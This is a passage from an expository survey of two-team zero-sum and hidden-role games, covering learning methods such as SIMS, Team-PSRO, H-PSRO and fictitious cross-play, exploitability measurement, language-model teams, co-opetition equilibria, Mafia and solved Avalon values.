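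Separate policies have another limitation that better training can't remove. The best strategy in team rock-paper-scissors is to play each move a third of the time. If teammates choose 1 independently with probabilities p and q, they play scissors with probability pq and rock with probability (1−p)(1−q). These can't both exceed 1/4, so they can't both be a third. Independent teammates can only guarantee an average loss of at most 0.155 per game, whereas teammates who share a random draw hidden from the opponent can guarantee 0.

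Conventions learned in self-play cause a different problem when partners change. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) reviews remedies for cooperative games in which players must work with partners they never trained with. One remedy, Other-Play, uses the game's symmetries during training to discourage arbitrary conventions. A team that trains and plays together can keep an arbitrary convention if it works well.

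### Giving teammates a shared signal

Cacciamani and colleagues build the shared draw into the policies. Their method, SIMS (signal mediated strategies), has two stages:

1. The teammates play many training games in which they see everything their partners see, including each other's moves. The algorithm records what they observed and did, then deletes from each player's record anything that player wouldn't see in the real game.
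2. A new network for each teammate learns to imitate these records. Besides the player's observation, it receives a signal drawn before the game and known only to the team. The algorithm learns how often to send each signal, and the networks learn what it means.

In the matching game, both teammates pick heads in about half the recorded games and both pick tails in the rest. Without a shared signal, two networks would each pick heads about half the time, but their choices would often differ. With two possible signals, they can learn to treat one as "both heads" and the other as "both tails". Penalising the networks for randomising after a signal pushes them towards definite plans.

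Only the first stage has a guarantee, which comes from a theorem about games such as Goofspiel, where teammates' information differs only because they don't see each other's moves. If teammates also hold private cards, the records come from players who saw their partner's card, and a network that never sees that card can't always imitate them. The evidence that the second-stage networks learn the right strategy is experimental.

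The experiments were small. In one, the team earned 100 for matching the opponent on heads and 50 for matching on tails, so the game is worth 33.3 to a team with a shared signal and 17.2 to one without. SIMS came close to the optimum in this game and in a version with two moves per teammate. Three other learning methods, including one that also used signals, did not. SIMS's results were unstable when it collected its records with a learning method that isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium.

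In the other test, two defenders on a grid had three steps to reach one of four sites before an attacker struck, and they won only if both were at the attacked site. The networks learned to send both defenders to the same site, with a different site for each signal. The test is the matching game with four actions, so defenders who move independently can't guarantee more than a 1/16 chance of winning, compared with 1/4 for a coordinated pair.

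### Growing a population of teams

McAleer and colleagues extend *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), a 2017 method for two-player games, to two teams. Their algorithm, Team-PSRO, is the learned form of column generation, except that both sides build up a list of joint plans. Each plan is now a set of trained policies, one for each teammate. The algorithm starts with one plan per team and repeats these steps:

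1. Simulate matches between every plan on one list and every plan on the other, and enter the average scores in a payoff table.
2. Solve this small table as a two-player zero-sum game. The solution gives each team a probability for each of its plans.
3. For each team, use reinforcement learning to train a new set of teammates against the other team's mixture, and add them to the list.

The algorithm stops when the new teammates no longer do better than the current mixture. Before a match, each team secretly draws one plan from its mixture, so the policies don't have to provide the correlation.

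Step 3 is easier than self-play because the opponent's mixture stays fixed while the new teammates learn, which makes their task cooperative. They can still get stuck, though. Against a team that always plays scissors, two new teammates who start with fair coins will learn to play rock together, but two who each start by choosing 1 with probability above two thirds will drift back to scissors. PSRO methods therefore usually train each new team from scratch, which takes a lot of computation. When Xu and colleagues let PSRO continue from earlier policies instead, it got stuck on scissors, as self-play did.

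The training method in step 3, MAPPO, uses an extra network called a *critic* that estimates how well the team is doing. The critic can take every player's cards as input during training because the players don't need the critic in a real match.

McAleer and colleagues also propose a version called mix-and-match, which combines players from different plans. Ten plans for a team of two contain ten first players and ten second players, who can form 100 pairs. This adds 90 plans without any new training, but if both teams do this, the payoff table grows from 100 entries to 10,000, and each entry requires simulated matches.

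If every best response is exact, both versions end at a TMECor. If the learned responses are always within ε of the best, Team-PSRO gives an approximate TMECor once it stops. There is no useful limit on how long that takes, because in some games the algorithm has to add every joint plan.

With exact best responses, both versions needed fewer rounds than fictitious team-play to reach a given accuracy in four-player Kuhn poker with 13 card ranks and in a small dice game. Mix-and-match needed the fewest rounds, but it took longer overall because filling in the table took more time than finding best responses. McAleer and colleagues also found that progress in Kuhn poker could stall even with exact best responses.

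In a four-player version of Google Research Football, training took most of the time and the extra simulations added little. Mix-and-match did best and self-play, the only rival method tested, did worst, both in matches against the game's built-in opponent and in Elo ratings, which are computed from match results as in chess. Self-play used the same reinforcement-learning algorithm, so this is good evidence that the population helped, but it doesn't show how close the team was to a TMECor.

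### Teammates with different roles

In Team-PSRO, teammates share one network, which speeds up training but can make some joint plans impossible. *Computing Ex Ante Equilibrium in Heterogeneous Zero-Sum Team Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a modified version of team rock-paper-scissors. Each player chooses a or b. A team plays scissors if its first player chooses b, rock if both choose a, and paper if only the second player chooses b.

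Suppose the opponents always play rock, and the teammates both choose a with the same probability x. They play paper with probability x(1−x) and scissors with probability 1−x, so their average score is −(1−x)². This is highest at x = 1, where they also always play rock. Team-PSRO therefore stops with both teams always playing rock, although teammates with separate policies would play paper and win every game.

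The argument depends on the network getting the same input for both teammates. If the input includes the player's position in the team, one network can give the teammates different roles, so the limitation comes from how the policy is shared.

The paper's remedy, H-PSRO, gives each teammate a separate policy and trains them one at a time, each accounting for the changes that earlier teammates have just made. When this works, no teammate's update undoes another's. In the example above, the first player gains nothing by leaving a, but the second switches to b, and the team plays paper.

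Liu and colleagues also tested a game worth 2.2 to the first team. A team with one shared policy could guarantee at most 1.05, while H-PSRO found the equilibrium almost exactly. They then trained teams for StarCraft battles. On a map with eight units a side, the team trained with H-PSRO won 89% of its matches against a team trained with MAT, a standard cooperative method, while the team trained with Team-PSRO won 18%. Both methods produced teams that won at least 95% of their matches on every map against teams trained with MAPPO.

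The H-PSRO paper states as a theorem that H-PSRO is never more exploitable than Team-PSRO. The proof assumes that H-PSRO ends at a true equilibrium, so it compares an ideal run of H-PSRO with a flawed run of Team-PSRO. Training teammates in turn guarantees only that the team's reward doesn't fall. In the original team rock-paper-scissors, teammates who both choose 1 against scissors are still stuck, because whoever changes first makes the team lose.

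*Leveraging Team Correlation for Approximating Equilibrium in Two-Team Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a related algorithm, S-PSRO, which also trains teammates in turn. It aims for a weaker solution than a TMECor, one that lies between a Nash equilibrium and a TMECor and is stable against a limited set of joint changes in strategy. The set can grow with the available computing time. The resulting team is safe only against opponents who coordinate no better than the set allows.

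### Self-play with a team that looks for weaknesses

Xu and colleagues try to keep the speed of self-play while avoiding its pitfalls. Their algorithm, *fictitious cross-play*, trains two teams at once. The main team plays about 20% of its matches against itself and the rest against its own earlier versions and a population of *counter teams*. Each counter team starts from scratch, or from an early stage of training, and learns to beat fixed earlier versions of the main team.

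In team rock-paper-scissors, the main team can still end up always playing scissors. A new counter team then learns to play rock, which forces the main team to change. The main team never has to restart training, so it keeps the skills it has learned.

Xu and colleagues prove that, in their game with ten or more players, independent learners can reach the good equilibrium from more starting points when their opponent stays fixed. They don't prove that fictitious cross-play as a whole converges. In team rock-paper-scissors, fictitious cross-play reached the equilibrium quickly, while PSRO was still circling it after the same number of training steps. They also tested a game in which every player should pursue the same reward, but two players attacking together can wipe out the other team's reward unless someone defends it. Self-play methods learned not to attack, since a lone attacker achieves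 nothing. Fictitious cross-play and the standard form of PSRO both reached the equilibrium, but PSRO needed many more steps.

They then tried a battle between two teams of three on a grid. Teams trained by self-play stayed at the edge of the map and attacked towards the enemy from there, because a player who advances alone faces three opponents. Teams trained by fictitious cross-play waited and then attacked together. Their estimated exploitability was 10.6, compared with 21.2 for the best of six other methods. In full 11-a-side football, teams trained by fictitious cross-play won more than 94% of matches against the hardest built-in opponent and against Tikick, a program that first learned from recorded matches. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2025) have since generalised the method in *Learning Global Nash Equilibrium in Team Competitive Games with Generalized Fictitious Cross-Play*.

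Teammates can also learn to coordinate without a population. In *Team-Fictitious Play for Reaching Team-Nash Equilibrium in Multi-team Games*, each player responds to what their teammates did last and to what the other teams have done on average. Players sometimes repeat their last action instead of updating it. Without this inertia, two teammates who want to match but start on different sides could swap sides forever.

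### How exploitable is a trained team?

Counterfactual regret minimisation reduces *exploitability*, the sum of what each team could earn with a best response to the other's strategy. Exploitability is 0 exactly when the strategies form a TMECor. In small games, researchers can compute the best responses with an integer program. In football they can't, so they train a new team against the fixed strategy and use its score instead. This gives a lower bound, because the trained team can't score more than the best response would.

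A low estimate can mean that the strategy is good or that the attacker learned badly. If each trained attacker falls short of the best response by at most δ, the true exploitability is at most the estimate plus 2δ, but measuring δ would require computing the best response. In the modified rock-paper-scissors game, no trained attacker can beat rock when teammates must share a policy, so the estimate is 0 even though the true exploitability is 2, the largest possible value.

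The S-PSRO paper tests each strategy against attackers trained in several ways. The table shows its estimates for grid battles with 12 players a side, averaged over three runs. Lower values are better for the strategy.

| How the attackers trained or chose | S-PSRO | Team-PSRO | PSRO with one network per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| One teammate at a time | 13.0 | 28.2 | 16.2 |
| One network choosing for the whole team | −1.2 | 4.9 | 2.5 |
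| One policy that all teammates share | −2.1 | 6.7 | 2.1 |
| Each teammate independently | 0.4 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| Choosing at random, without training | −7.7 | −4.7 | −5.0 |

The battle is the same for both sides, so an opposing team could copy the strategy it faces and break even. True exploitability is therefore never negative, and a negative estimate means the attackers did worse than they would have by copying. The best estimate for each strategy is the largest in its column. By that measure S-PSRO was the least exploitable, but a better attacker might change the ranking.

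The ranking of the methods also depends on the size of the battle. PSRO with one network per team did best with three or six players a side and worst with 16, when the network had to choose among about 10²¹ joint actions. The H-PSRO paper reports the same figures for 6, 12 and 16 players, so the two papers' results on these battles come from one experiment.

Elo ratings and win rates don't require finding a best response, but they depend on which opponents a team has faced. In a group that mostly plays scissors, a team that always plays rock will have a high rating. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) shows the same effect in a card game without teams, using 1.33 million matches between trained agents, simple programs and language models. Changing how often an agent practised against outside opponents produced the best player against outsiders, but one of the weakest against the other trained agents. Which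 agent ranked first also depended on whether the ranking counted games won or opponents beaten.

*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses exploitability to choose which policy to add to the population during training. Its algorithm estimates how exploitable the whole population would be after adding each candidate, then adds the one with the lowest estimate. It outperformed earlier PSRO methods in the two-player games where it was tested. The estimates would be harder to trust for teams, because a team trained to attack the population can fail through poor teamwork even when the population is exploitable.

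### Teams of language models

Large language models can play games they weren't trained on, and copies of the same model might coordinate simply because they reason alike. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this with 13 models in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. Each copy was told that the other players ran the same model, but the copies couldn't exchange messages and played each game once.

In two-player games, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna usually did better than the baseline Nash equilibrium and often came close to the best joint outcome. Several smaller models did badly when the players had to choose different actions, because identical players with the same information tend to make the same choice.

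The games between two teams of two or three used only the 11 smaller models, because running the other two would have cost too much. With two actions per player, DeepSeek-R1 14B and Gemma 4 e4B did better than the baseline in most types of game. With three actions, nearly every model fell below it. Sinishaw and colleagues suggest that extra actions make it harder to guess how teammates will divide their choices.

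We can't tell much from these scores about how well a team of language models would do against an opponent. They measure the two teams' combined payoff, which is constant in a strictly zero-sum game, so Sinishaw and colleagues left such games out. Teammates also can't replace a secret draw by reasoning alike. In the matching game, two copies of a model that both favour heads will agree with each other, but an adversary running the same model can predict their choice and pick tails.

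## What if teammates want different things or do not know who is on their side?

The earlier results assume that teammates have the same payoff and know who is on their team. A programmer who trains a team can give every member the same reward, but countries, companies and police forces that join together against an opponent keep their own interests. In some games, the players don't know who their teammates are.

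### When each member has a private share

Teammates' interests can conflict over how much effort each puts in. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) models a team that divides its output equally, while each member bears the full burden of their own work. In a team of six, a member who gives up 1 to produce 3 for the team gets back only 0.5, so they don't do the work. In larger teams, each member's share is smaller still, and equilibrium effort falls.

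A manager can respond by dividing the rewards differently. *Dividing the Spoils* (2026) studies two teams that meet in several battles. Each team's manager splits a fixed budget among the members who fight. In equilibrium, both managers split their budgets in the same proportions, even if one has more to spend. They assign a large share to a battle only if extra incentives can change its result and that result is likely to decide the contest.

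Private shares also undermine plans agreed before play. One member can gain while the team loses, so a plan works only if each member wants to follow it. An ordinary team needs no such incentive constraints.

### The co-opetition equilibrium

Youzhi Zhang's *Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* builds this requirement into a new solution concept. A *co-opetition equilibrium* (CoE) consists of a correlated strategy x for the team and a strategy y for a single adversary. The adversary can't gain by switching, and no teammate can gain by replacing the action that the plan gives them. Formally, for every teammate i, assigned action a and alternative a′,

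$$\sum_{c} x(a,c)\,\bigl[u_i(a,c,y)-u_i(a',c,y)\bigr]\;\ge\;0,$$

where c runs over the other teammates' joint actions and u_i is teammate i's own payoff. The sum takes account of what a teammate can infer about the others from their own instruction.

This second condition defines a *correlated equilibrium* among the teammates. In a correlated equilibrium of the whole game, the adversary could also receive recommendations linked to the team's, but in a CoE the adversary randomises separately and never sees the team's draw. A TMECor also hides the draw from the adversary, but it maximises the team's guarantee and places no condition on individual teammates. A CoE need not maximise anything, so Zhang also defines a *team-maximising* CoE, which gives the teammates the highest total payoff of any CoE.

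In the TMECor of the matching game, both teammates follow one hidden coin while the adversary flips another. If the first teammate keeps 70% of the prize and the second 30%, both still want to follow the coin, because a teammate who deviates loses the match and earns nothing.

Now suppose they split the prize equally, but the second teammate must pay the first a fee whenever the first picks heads. The fee moves money within the team, so the team's total and the adversary's payoff don't change. The table shows the first teammate's expected payoff against an adversary who flips a fair coin, when the plan is tails.

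| Division of the prize | Obey | Switch to heads | Highest team total in a CoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 0.35 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Equal, with a fee of 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1/2 |
| Equal, with a fee of 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0 |

With a fee of 0.6, the first teammate always does better by playing heads, because their half of the prize is at most 0.5. The adversary therefore picks tails and the team never wins, although a planner who looked only at the total payoff would still recommend flipping the coin.

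With a fee of 0.3, the plan holds only if the adversary picks heads at most 40% of the time. The team's plan makes heads and tails equally good for the adversary, who is therefore willing to do this but has no particular reason to. If the adversary did pick heads 40% of the time, the teammates could raise their total to 0.6 by both always picking tails. So teammates in a CoE can sometimes gain by deviating together, which is never possible in a TMECor.

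Zhang uses a *price of ignoring heterogeneity* to measure the damage from treating teammates' payoffs as identical, and shows that this price has no upper limit. The price is a difference between payoffs, so multiplying every payoff by ten also multiplies the price by ten. The paper has proofs and worked examples but no experiments, so it doesn't show how often private interests upset a plan in realistic games.

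### What private interests do to the computation

A CoE always exists, because every Nash equilibrium is one. The teammates' independent strategies count as a correlated strategy with no correlation.

Linear programming quickly finds a correlated equilibrium for players with fixed payoffs and no adversary, but Zhang proves that finding a CoE is PPAD-complete, even with two teammates and a zero-sum payoff table. The proof takes any two-player game, makes one player the adversary and the other a teammate, and adds a second teammate who has only one action. The second teammate's payoff is minus the sum of the other two, which makes the new game zero-sum. The team has nothing to coordinate, so the new game's CoEs are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game.

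This trick does not work when teammates have identical payoffs. *Algorithms and Complexity for Computing Nash Equilibria in Adversarial Team Games* relied on a single function that improves as every teammate learns, but no such function exists for teammates with unrelated interests.

Computing the team-maximising CoE is NP-hard. To show this, Zhang adapts a construction by Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm that turns a logical formula into a two-player game. The game always has an equilibrium that gives each player 2. It has another kind, which gives each player 1, only if the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment makes it true. Once the extra teammate is added, the team's total is minus the adversary's payoff, so the best total is −1 if the formula is satisfiable and −2 if it isn't.

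The problem becomes easy again under Zhang's *consistency condition*, which requires that whenever a teammate swaps an assigned action for another, the team's gain or loss is a positive multiple of that teammate's own. No teammate can then gain at the team's expense, so the incentive constraints hold automatically at the team's optimum. The game reduces to a two-player zero-sum game between the team and the adversary, which linear programming solves in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table.

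Fixed percentage shares satisfy the condition, and so does a side payment whose size depends only on the adversary's action, because no teammate can affect it. The fee in the matching game and private effort both break it. The condition doesn't make a TME easy to compute when teammates randomise independently, because games where teammates have identical payoffs satisfy it and computing their TME is still NP-hard.

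*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (2025) gives a related result for teams without an opponent. Selfish play is optimal for the team exactly when, near the equilibrium, each player's private incentive and the team's incentive push that player's action in the same direction.

Equilibria of consistent games are also interchangeable, so if the team plays its part of one and the adversary plays its part of another, the result is still an equilibrium. Zhang gives a game where this fails. Two equilibria both give the team 1, but the first teammate receives it in one and the second teammate receives it in the other. If the team follows the first equilibrium and the adversary follows the second, the second teammate can take the payoff by changing action. The team therefore has to choose an equilibrium again, a problem that a unique value had largely removed.

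Zhang's motivating example is the United Nations' 2030 Agenda for Sustainable Development. Each country chooses when to phase out fossil fuels, and the adversary sets the level of the Earth's resources. Because no real adversary sets that level, such a model produces a plan for the worst case rather than a forecast.

### An uninformed majority

In the party game Mafia, also called Werewolf, a few players are secretly assigned to the mafia and know one another. The rest are citizens, who know only their own role. By day, everyone votes to eliminate one player, whose role then becomes public. By night, the mafia secretly eliminates a citizen. The citizens win if they eliminate the whole mafia first.

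Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008), in *Mafia*, found the citizens' best strategy. Every player announces a random number at the same moment, and the remainder when the sum is divided by the number of players determines whom to eliminate. One honest player is enough to make the choice random, and the citizens can enforce the result while they hold a majority. Mafia members can behave exactly as citizens would, so every player looks equally suspicious and the citizens can't do better than this.

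A small mafia is surprisingly strong under this rule. With 25 players, one mafia member wins about 25% of games, two win 46% and five win 85%. Braverman and colleagues prove that the sides have comparable chances when the mafia's size is roughly the square root of the number of players. If the citizens have a single detective, who learns one player's allegiance each night, the mafia needs to be a fixed fraction of the players for the chances to be comparable. The result with a detective also assumes that citizens can vote anonymously and exchange secret messages.

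The mafia's members need to learn who their teammates are, which is usually a moderator's job. *A Moderatorless Protocol for Werewolf* (Kitamura, Kiya and Ono, 2026) replaces the moderator with ordinary playing cards. Everyone watches the same sequence of card moves, but its meaning depends on a player's secret role, so the werewolves can recognise one another without private messages.

### The hidden-role equilibrium

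*Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the first general theory of games in which some players do not know who is on their side. Its model also covers computer networks in which an attacker secretly controls some machines, and a chess player with two advisers, one of whom wants the player to lose.

One way to analyze a hidden-role game is to split each player into two versions, one that acts if the player is loyal and one that acts if the player is an adversary. Other players see only the shared name, so they can't tell which version made a move. The loyal versions form a team with fixed membership, and the adversarial versions form the opposing side. A *hidden-role equilibrium* is a team maxmin equilibrium (TME) of this larger game. The loyal team chooses its strategies and its rules for exchanging messages, and the adversaries respond knowing both.

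A TMECor would be unsuitable because its secret draw takes place before the game, when the players don't yet have roles. Anyone who shares the secret might become an adversary.

The order in which the two sides commit to their strategies also matters. If the adversaries committed first, every loyal player could open the game by announcing the same long random password. The adversaries couldn't know it because they had already fixed their strategy, so everyone's role would be obvious. With private messages available, the two orders therefore give the same value only if hiding the roles makes no difference.

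### Public and private messages

In one version of the matching game, five players each pick heads or tails, and one of them is secretly the adversary. The loyal players win only if all five choices match. If everyone knew who the adversary was, the other four could all follow a coin flip hidden from the adversary and win half the time.

With hidden roles and no messages, the loyal players can guarantee only 1/16, by flipping separate coins. Public messages don't raise this, because the adversary hears everything the loyal players hear. Private messages raise it to 1/6. A trusted mediator could achieve this by picking one of 12 patterns at random and privately telling each player which side to choose. In two of the patterns all five players choose the same side, and in the other ten exactly one player differs.

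Suppose the adversary is instructed to pick heads. Six patterns are possible. In four of them, one other player picks tails and the rest pick heads, so the loyal players have already lost. In the remaining two, the other four players all pick heads or all pick tails. The adversary can spoil only one of these, so the loyal players have a one in six chance of winning.

The five players can replace the mediator with *secure multi-party computation*, a technique from cryptography that lets a group compute a result together so that each person learns only their own part. If the players have private channels and most of them are honest, the dishonest ones can lie about their own inputs but can't spy on the computation or stop it, except with a tiny probability.

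Carminati and colleagues show that the mediator can then ask every player, adversaries included, what they have seen and recommend an action to each. Adversaries may lie, but a lie that no loyal player could have told would expose them. This limits their options enough that the game can be converted into a two-player zero-sum game of manageable size.

| Adversaries, always a minority | No messages | Public messages | Private messages |
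|---|---|---|---|
| Act as one player | NP-complete | NP-hard | polynomial time |
| Act separately | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-hard | coNP-hard |

In a coNP problem, a "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. Adversaries who know one another may still belong in the second row, because each receives private messages the others don't see. So a mediator keeps the computational advantage it has in ordinary team games, but only if the loyal players form a majority and their opponents share everything they learn.

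### What hiding the roles costs

Carminati and colleagues define the *price of hidden roles* as the team's value when roles are public divided by its value when they are hidden. If the loyal team would be certain to win with public roles, the price is at most 1/p, where p is the probability of the most likely assignment of roles, because the team can always bet on that assignment and win with probability at least p. The price reaches 1/p in a game where every loyal player must name all the adversaries, since the team can do no better than this bet.

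With two adversaries among five players, the price is at most 10, but the price of uncorrelation can grow without limit as players get more actions.

Seemingly useless information can remove the disadvantage of not knowing who is on your side. Suppose that two of three players are loyal, and the group wins if it elects a loyal player. If the loyal players' role cards are identical, they can win at most two thirds of the time. If one card says "loyal A" and the other "loyal B", they can always win. Both loyal players announce their cards, so an adversary who claims to be loyal has to copy one of them. The group then elects a player who claimed a loyal card that nobody else claimed.

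### Solving Avalon

In Avalon, players choose people to go on missions, and any adversary on a mission can make it fail. The loyal team needs three successes in five rounds. Many versions add Merlin, a loyal player who knows who the adversaries are, but the adversaries win if they identify Merlin at the end. Merlin does not know that the player called Mordred is an adversary. Percival, who is loyal, sees Merlin and an adversary called Morgana without knowing which is which.

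The five-player game has at least 10⁵⁶ information sets, and both sizes of game have two adversaries. With a mediator, the loyal players can all propose and approve the same mission, so the adversaries can't influence the votes. This and other simplifications shrank the largest game that Carminati and colleagues solved to 26 million endings, and they computed the loyal team's exact chance of winning against the best possible opponents.

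| Special roles | 5 players | 6 players |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| Merlin | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Merlin, Mordred | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| Merlin, two Mordreds | 27.8% | 29.1% |
| Merlin, Mordred, Percival, Morgana | 55.8% | too large to solve |

The first two rows match values that Paul Christiano worked out by hand in 2018. In the fourth row, Merlin can't see either Mordred and so knows nothing useful, but having one distinctive loyal player still helps the team in the same way as the marked cards. The loyal players therefore win more often than a simple estimate suggests. They win 30% of five-player games without Merlin, and adding Merlin lets the adversaries also win by guessing who Merlin is, which they would do a third of the time. That would leave the loyal players with 20%.

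These percentages assume that players can run cryptographic protocols between moves. People who can only talk aloud around a table can guarantee at most these percentages against perfect opponents, and possibly much less.
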